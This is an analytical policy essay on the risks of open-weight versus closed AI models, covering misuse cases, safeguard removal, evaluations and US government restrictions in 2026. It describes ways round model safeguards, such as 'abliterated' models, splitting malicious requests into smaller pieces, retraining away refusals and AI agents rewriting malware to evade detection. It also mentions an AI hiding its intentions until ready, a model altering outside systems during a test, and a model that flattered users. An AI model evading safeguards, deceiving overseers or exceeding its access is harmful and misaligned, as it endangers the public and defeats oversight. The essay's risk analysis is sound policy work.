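The objection is strongest against using centralisation to prevent misuse. Centralising cannot contain capabilities that open-weight models already have. An American project on its own could delay public access to capabilities that only closed models have until Chinese developers caught up. An agreement that included China might add a few years, but neither could permanently keep those capabilities from terrorists.

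A delay may still be well worth having. Companies can repair many software weaknesses within months if they know about them, so even a short head start could prevent a lot of attacks. Defence is harder in biology, where Anthropic fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. If preparing a defence takes four years and the capability stays private for the first two, the world is exposed for two years instead of four. That is an improvement, but it would be misleading to call it containment.

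The objection is weaker against centralisation as a protection from loss of control, at least at first. The systems most likely to escape human control are probably the most capable ones, and downloading existing models doesn't give people the enormous clusters needed to train the next generation. Kimi K3.1 Pro's presence on thousands of servers doesn't prevent governments from stopping a training run ten times larger than any before. Other countries' frontier projects might prevent a single country from stopping such a run, but that objection would apply even if nobody had ever published a model's weights.

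Yet a frontier target becomes a fixed-capability target as it ages. Suppose a centralised project discovers that systems above a certain level tend to resist human control, and stops there. At most of the rates in the table, ordinary companies could afford to train such a system a few years later, and any of them might be less careful. The pause would have been useful only if researchers had learned during it how to control such systems or defend against them. Astral Codex Ten is fairly optimistic about this, because it expects closed models to stay about six months ahead and suggests that well-behaved ones could use the time to prepare defences. But it also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

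Centralising could still dangerously concentrate power even though open-weight models have spread. A project that failed to keep last year's capabilities from the public could still be the only organisation with this year's, and the newest systems would matter most in a seizure of power.

Trying to contain older capabilities as well would worsen this danger, because the government would have to monitor smaller computers and more people each year to enforce the same limit.

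## Are open-weight models more dangerous than closed ones?

An open-weight model is easier to misuse than a closed model with the same abilities, because nobody can cut off people who misuse it. But the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and a new open-weight model may add little to what people could already download. How dangerous a release is depends heavily on whether it is compared with closed models or with the open-weight models already available.

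### Compared with what?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) measure the marginal risk of misuse against either closed models or older technology such as web search. Developers often use a third baseline, the open-weight models other companies have already released.

Suppose a criminal group with a new open-weight model has a 5 percent chance of carrying out an attack. This number and the ones below are invented.

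| What the group would otherwise use | Its chance of success | Risk added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 3 points |
| The best earlier open-weight model | 4% | 1 point |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 3% | 2 points |
| A better closed model whose safeguards the group has evaded | 7% | None |

The developer could truthfully say that its release adds one percentage point, and a critic that it more than doubles the risk compared with web search. If four more releases each add one point, the group's chance rises to 9 percent, even though no single developer raised it much.

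Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step assessment, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Researchers should specify the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, present evidence of the marginal risk (the risk a release adds), consider how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most studies hadn't clearly measured marginal risk.

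A lack of evidence in early 2024 doesn't show that the risk was low, and some of their judgements are now out of date. For instance, they thought that using AI to find software weaknesses added little risk, but models can now turn many of those weaknesses into working attacks.

### Control after release

People who run their own copy of a model can remove its safeguards, nobody can reliably monitor what they do with it, and the developer can't take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an example of why withdrawal matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it couldn't have done with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than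 3 million times a month.

People commonly remove safeguards from open-weight models. CBS News reported that searching Hugging Face for "abliterated", a word for models altered to stop refusing requests, brings up more than 8,000 models. Many of their users may simply find refusals annoying, but some of the harm is well documented. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

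Criminals and governments misuse closed models too. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure covers every kind of rule violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it isn't a measure of serious crime. The company described its most notable cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026:

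- A Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to state espionage, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.
- Suspected members of an extortion gang took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company.
- A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired it, apparently without success.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) concludes that, in the cyber cases, Claude made attacks cheaper but did not create new kinds. Anthropic's safeguards stopped some of this work. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it did worse when the user split the work into smaller pieces. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

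Developers of closed models also make mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic processed 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months while its filters for biological weapons were off. That total doesn't show how many conversations, if any, were dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic found that two of its models were unusually vulnerable to harmful misuse when operating a computer and had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

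None of this shows that people misuse closed models more than open ones, since a developer will find more misuse the more closely it watches. Anthropic can publish a list of cases because it can see what its customers do, but nobody can compile a similar list for people who run Kimi on their own machines.

One of Anthropic's cases allows a rough comparison between open-weight and closed models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the software. But the system ran on local models, presumably open-weight ones, and the ban didn't affect it.

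### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had mostly checked whether their models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about how the models behave after someone retrains them. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might.

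Researchers studying an open-weight model imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and gave it a web browser, and trained another in hacking on 264 puzzles from security competitions. Further training also reduced refusals almost to zero without making the model less capable.

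On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than a leading DeepSeek model with web access. The version retrained for hacking performed worse than o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

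OpenAI counts a model as "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Its internal safety group concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss-120b fell short of this, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI decided that the added risk was small and published the weights.

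Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models, so they probably overstated its danger relative to the others. But they used simple tools and fairly little training data, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also warned that a series of small steps could eventually produce a very dangerous open model, and that developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

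Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged its own release against its own standards, without outside oversight. SecureBio took part in the testing, which partly addresses the objection, but OpenAI still made the decision. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

### Who gains more from wide access?

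On 24 July 2026, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. They also argue that when many people can examine a model, more of them can find its faults and develop safeguards. Closed models, they say, can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

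Dario Amodei replied a few days later in the Anthropic statement. He denied wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". But he didn't accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, or that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite at least as likely. He wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, so that the question can be decided on evidence.

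Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent them computers, and Hugging Face distributes the weights. Mistral and Reflection publish models, and DoorDash uses them. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, since it mainly sells access to closed models. Anthropic competes with open models and didn't sign. Amodei says protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal.

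Testing could still remove much of that competition. Astral Codex Ten points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the industry is right, Amodei's praise for harmless open models may soon no longer apply to the best ones.

The letter's argument about defenders deals almost entirely with cybersecurity, and its signatories don't discuss biology. The two risks need separate answers, because defenders can copy a software patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, but they can't do that with a vaccine.

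### Cybersecurity

Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is the best example of an open model helping a defender. According to CBS News, its staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 because the safeguards of closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, had misclassified reverse-engineering the attack as an attempt to carry one out. Running the model on their own systems also meant they didn't have to send sensitive evidence to another company.

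In an article for the Atlantic Council, a lawyer at a venture capital firm with AI investments argues that the episode proves AI risks don't divide neatly into open and closed. That is fair, since a closed developer's agents caused the damage and an open model helped to investigate it. But the attack happened because a company failed to control its own agents, so we can't infer from it how often criminals would misuse a model that anyone can download.

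The feature that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face would also make it useful to an attacker. In tests published in July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It is often impossible to tell from the task alone whether the person asking is a defender. The developer of a closed model could check its customers' identities and give trusted defenders a less restricted version, though that wouldn't have helped Hugging Face unless someone had arranged it before the attack.

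CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber abilities at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Soon afterwards it tested Kimi K3 together with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
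| Full control of the target program, out of 41 tasks | – | 0 | 20 on average |

The simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation of a self-hosted copy, also found it strong on short, well-defined hacking tasks.

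One success in ten trials could still matter, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, seven attempts give a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of at least one success. But ten trials are too few to establish the true rate, which could plausibly be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker can retry endlessly when searching a copy of some software for weaknesses, but that repeated failures on someone's live network are likely to attract attention.

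The official tests don't directly compare how dangerous open and closed models are to the public. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, but a criminal using the same models has to get past those safeguards. The closed models are therefore less useful to most criminals than their scores suggest. The official test of Kimi K3 was also preliminary and doesn't cover the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

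Wide access probably does help cybersecurity defenders, who can use the same models as attackers to find and repair weaknesses first. But it helps only those who act on it. A bank with a security team can scan its software every night, while a small clinic may go years without updating its computers. Anthropic also found that when security products recognised the Russian-speaking operator's malware, the operator's AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer recognised. Anthropic could cut off the operator's access because the model was closed, but someone doing the same with an open model could carry on.

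### Biology

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

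The main measure was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), but that could also have been chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

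Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because the real rates were much lower, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

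The trial compared AI with the internet and included no open-weight models, so it doesn't measure what open models add to closed ones. However, participants used versions of the closed models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so they faced fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. Open-weight models have probably matched the abilities of those mid-2025 models by now. If so, the trial gives a rough idea of what such an open model could do for an inexperienced person.

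The trial can't show how much Kimi K3.1 Pro would help the same person, let alone a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. People may also have become better at using AI since 2025. On the other hand, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

The cases Anthropic found involved trained biologists. Its September report includes five cases of researchers using Claude for advanced biology that could also serve weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Users got round regional restrictions and disguised their purpose, McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. One case involved a military research institute, and others concerned bird flu and venom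 toxins, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The bird flu case was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

Research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, and outsiders can't check these cases because Anthropic didn't name the people or institutions. The cases also don't show what an open model would have contributed, or whether the banned researchers switched to one.

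Tests of open models have also mostly measured their willingness to discuss dangerous biology, not their competence at it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it didn't grade the answers for accuracy. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting Kimi 2.6 past its restrictions, and the model then offered plans for biological and other attacks. CBS News doesn't report whether anyone checked that the plans would work, and a novice may not be able to tell.

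Amodei's argument is strongest in biology, where defence takes years even if everything goes well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. US regulators authorised the first vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast, but vaccinating most of the world took far longer. AI may shorten vaccine design, but factories still have to make billions of doses and nurses have to give them, and releasing a model's weights does little to speed up either step.

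### Safeguards that survive modification

Open-weight models would be much less worrying if developers could make their safeguards last. Casper and colleagues think enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the retraining expensive. A safeguard that costs an attacker $10 million to remove would stop most criminals, though not a government.

The most promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, while filtering removes documents on subjects such as dangerous viruses from the training data. Deep Ignorance, a study described in The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models kept their general abilities but scored close to random guessing on questions about dangerous biology. Even after further training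 on 300 million tokens of the missing material, they did much worse on those questions than unfiltered models. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1 percent.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information they hadn't learned in training when researchers supplied it along with a question. None of the defences the team tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

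Filtering also worked poorly for gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from its training data and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. But gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut in the same way. Halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it, which may explain why the result differed from that of Deep Ignorance. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests.

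A model trained without any virology is no use to a vaccine researcher. In cybersecurity, removing only the dangerous knowledge may be close to impossible, because finding a weakness takes the same knowledge whether one wants to repair it or exploit it. It is also unclear how well the Deep Ignorance results apply to larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the Deep Ignorance models, and larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. A developer that discovers after months of training that its filter was inadequate may have to start again.

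Modular training might avoid some of this loss. It aims to confine certain knowledge to a separable part of the model, so that a developer could publish the model without that part and keep the complete version for vetted users. Amodei, a leading critic of the July letter, mentions recent research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company, as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but he gives no results. The stripped model could presumably still use information that someone gave it, as the filtered models did.

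Other research aims to prevent loss of control. The Counterfactual describes an experiment in which adding training documents about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent. The effect weakened during later training but didn't disappear. Adding such documents might make open models less likely to misbehave when honest users run them, but it offers little protection against someone who deliberately trains a model to do harm.

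### Would a small disaster come first?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks open-weight models probably can't stay legal forever. But he wouldn't put effort into banning them now, because he expects a limited disaster to provoke a ban before a much larger one becomes possible. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He doesn't apply this argument to a superintelligent AI that wanted to take over, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

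Alexander concedes that there may be no small biological attack in time to serve as a warning. Suppose someone attempts a serious attack once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from slightly useful to extremely dangerous. The chance of at least one attempt in that year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. He argues that AI would probably also make attempts more frequent. If it doubled their frequency, the chance would rise to about 63 percent, which still leaves a 37 percent chance of no warning. He thinks AI-assisted hacking alone would be enough to alarm people, but a government frightened by hacking might prepare for more hacking and not for a pandemic.

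A warning is also useful only if people recognise it. If someone plans an attack with Claude, Anthropic may have a record of the conversations, but if they use a model on their own computer, investigators might never find the computer or learn that AI was involved.

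## What happens when governments restrict powerful models?

By early December 2026, the United States had restricted two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and no open-weight ones. Both models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June.

### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. An earlier draft would have required a 90-day government review before release, but the version he signed offered companies a voluntary 30-day review, according to The Next Web. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most powerful public model. Mythos 5, for a smaller group of customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

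On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

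Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. But The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reported that about 100 cybersecurity leaders also demanded a reversal within three days, complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

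The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. According to Lawfare, Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

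For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as sending it to their home country. But a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. Commerce might reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay answers that export rules don't treat giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

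A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the suspension ended through negotiation. Late in the month the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to let federal authorities test new models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as more about future models than about the jailbreak that started the dispute.

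OpenAI avoided a similar order by cooperating. It agreed to let the government approve every customer for its new model, GPT-5.6, according to an AFP report in Dawn. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models. ChinaTechNews carried the story in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which says a White House official denied that the administration approved releases. Both accounts could be accurate if officials vetted customers informally and OpenAI complied voluntarily.

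The June order took Fable offline within hours with a single letter, which is encouraging for people who want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model. But it also gave the President a say, without a vote in Congress, over who could use the best models, and Anthropic had reportedly refused earlier requests to withdraw Fable. That is less encouraging for people who worry about concentrated power. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

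The order did little to reduce the risk of loss of control, since Anthropic's American staff could go on using the models internally. It did disrupt their work, but less than Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) claim in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They argue that barring foreigners locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. But many of those engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover.

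### Did users switch to open models?

On 13 June, the day after Fable went offline, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and cited the order as evidence that American models were unreliable. Zhipu's shares rose 33 percent. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later, and a Japanese company advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the order. But training a large language model takes longer than a day, so the order can only have affected when these organisations released their models and how they advertised them.

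Some users changed their plans. The co-founder of a music start-up told AFP that losing Fable had made him see open models as an alternative, and the head of another company said that no one now buys from only one developer. In August, Senate Democrats, who had a political incentive to blame the Republican administration, claimed that unclear government policy had pushed American companies towards Chinese AI (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

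The usage figures are harder to interpret. On OpenRouter, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June, or about 4.4 points a month. At a steady rate, it would have dropped about 2.6 points in those 18 days even without the order. AFP doesn't give monthly figures, so the decline may have accelerated in June, but most of it probably came earlier. Chinese open-weight models had been gaining on OpenRouter since late 2024.

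Price is the more obvious cause. Closed models were becoming more expensive to use, and GLM-5.2 was nearly as good on several benchmarks. In October, more than three months after Fable came back, the three most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

Customers who lost Fable could also switch to another closed model, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available throughout. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. The order probably gave companies another reason to keep an open model in reserve. To measure how many moved their work, researchers would have to compare Fable's customers week by week with similar companies that had never used it.

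### Kimi K3 and the August framework

Officials turned to open-weight models after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, and the White House accused it of distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats this as an argument about trade. That seems right, since whether a model was stolen doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

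Anthropic didn't sign the July letter defending open weights, but The Next Web pointed out that it had made much the same argument about Fable in June. Anthropic had argued that a restriction takes a model away from people who obey rules while others find the same capability elsewhere. But Anthropic was asking to keep selling a model it could still withdraw. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei wanted the government to focus on chips, large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests.

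On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for the voluntary reviews that Trump had ordered in June. Reports differed on which open models it exempted. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) mentioned only American models. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, said officials had told the companies that Chinese models were exempt too.

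Bloomberg's version appears to be right. Ramkumar's details are consistent with it, since he wrote that only makers of closed American models would have to submit them. Several people briefed on the framework told Axios that it defines a covered model as closed-source, which excludes open models from every country (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). This evidence is second-hand, because the White House still hadn't published the text on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Officials also told companies that they might extend the framework to open models later (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

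Fortune (2026) noted that the exemption left the models that worried Washington most outside the scheme. Even without the exemption, a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to bring in Moonshot or Alibaba. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the scheme was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

The exemption is harder to justify for American developers. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the same scrutiny because of that. A review before release is, if anything, more valuable for an open model, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

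Some people argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, for example by fine-tuning. This isn't a very good answer, because the developer of a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it for a suspicious customer. It would be better to test the open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

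### Proposals from October to December

In October, Congress began to consider narrower restrictions. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese AI models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would make the Defense Department ban models from ten named Chinese developers and models substantially derived from theirs. Neither was law in mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described them.

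On 18 November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The article, carried by the Hindustan Times, called this a "name and shame" campaign. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration or would become a formal rule. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two committee chairmen investigating Chinese models, welcomed the idea.

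A company may not know that it is using an open model it should disclose, because people can rename and adapt the model and then build it into another product. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China warned about this two days later. The federal government might also have had to make a disclosure, because Reuters had found in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

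By early December, there was no public sign that officials had adopted the disclosure plan. The restrictions that had taken effect were on computing. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported on 3 December that Zhipu's next flagship was late and that the new limits on overseas data centres could push it into 2027. If the limits do delay it, chip controls may slow the release of open models that Washington cannot directly ban.

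### Why there was no general ban

The people who described the disclosure plan to Reuters said officials wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The timing fits this explanation. The August decision came less than two months before a summit with Xi Jinping, and Reuters reported the disclosure plan the day before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

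A ban would also have been expensive for American companies, which had few equally good domestic alternatives and would have paid far more for closed models. The administration generally dislikes regulation as well. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in August that an AI regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

That dislike hadn't protected Fable, but Fable had one owner, who could comply with an order the same evening. Once thousands of people have copies of Kimi K3, no company can withdraw them.

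Officials could have decided against a ban for any of these reasons without concluding that open models were safe, so the lack of a ban is weak evidence about how dangerous they think the models are.

### Whom each restriction would reach

| Restriction | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Law-abiding companies in the country | Criminals, foreign users, and companies that don't know which model a supplier uses |
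| Procurement rules | Government agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else |
| Sanctions on a developer | The developer, its paying customers and its business partners | People who already have the weights |
| Duties on hosting sites | Domestic download sites, cloud companies and their users | Foreign sites and private copies |
| Controls on publication | Developers the government has power over | Foreign developers, and models already public |

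A ban on business use would miss criminals, as Amodei pointed out in July. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Forbidding Airbnb to use Qwen would not have stopped that attacker. A ban might have hampered defenders, since Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate its own break-in. But a ban would reach the right people if it were meant to stop American companies from becoming dependent on Chinese suppliers.

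Procurement rules have a similar aim and are legally easier, because a government can generally decide what it buys. They can influence even companies that sell mostly to private customers, since a supplier may not want to maintain a second version of its software for the government. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a derived model. The defence bill covers models derived through distillation as well as fine-tuning. Nvidia relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models, so the Pentagon might have to decide whether an American company's flagship open models count as Chinese.

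Sanctions would hurt a developer but leave its models available. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it, yet it still publishes weights that Americans can download. Stronger financial sanctions could prevent Americans from paying Moonshot. These would affect large companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its licence requires them to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Someone running DeepSeek's model under its more permissive licence needs no such agreement.

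MacCarthy thinks bans could work better than critics suppose, because people usually get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A ban can apply to all of these companies. He compares such a ban with laws against child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people evade them.

MacCarthy's argument is strongest for the largest models. Most people who want to run Kimi K3.1 Pro have to rent the chips, and a cloud company could refuse to rent to them. His argument is weaker for a model that fits on a laptop. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but even slight retraining changes the file, and people can share weights directly or through foreign sites. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore hosts and wants China's help with them.

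Controls on publication would apply before any copies existed, but only to developers under the government's authority. American controls would bind Nvidia, Reflection and Meta. Just Security argues that stopping American releases would mostly shift users to Chinese models. China's government has the most power over Moonshot's releases, and it already requires security assessments for AI services offered to its public. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that China probably wouldn't want models as capable as Mythos to be open either.

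### Published weights in American export law

American export rules exempt published material. Harvard Law Review explains that software is no longer subject to them once it has been widely disseminated. *The open-weight paradox* describes how the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

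A company may need a licence to send a closed model to one customer in Shanghai, but may not need one to publish the same weights worldwide. The exception for published weights protects the free exchange of information. It is also practical, because nobody can check the nationality of each person who downloads a public file. Just Security notes that export controls on open models would require developers to identify their users, which would end open access and still wouldn't stop misuse at home. Lawyers who favour some controls would also apply them elsewhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that they can work only at the right chokepoints.

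Sanctions law also has an exception, the Berman Amendment, which prevents the President from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on it in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. Congress later passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. A restriction on Chinese model weights would likewise be more likely to survive in court if Congress had passed it.

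### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

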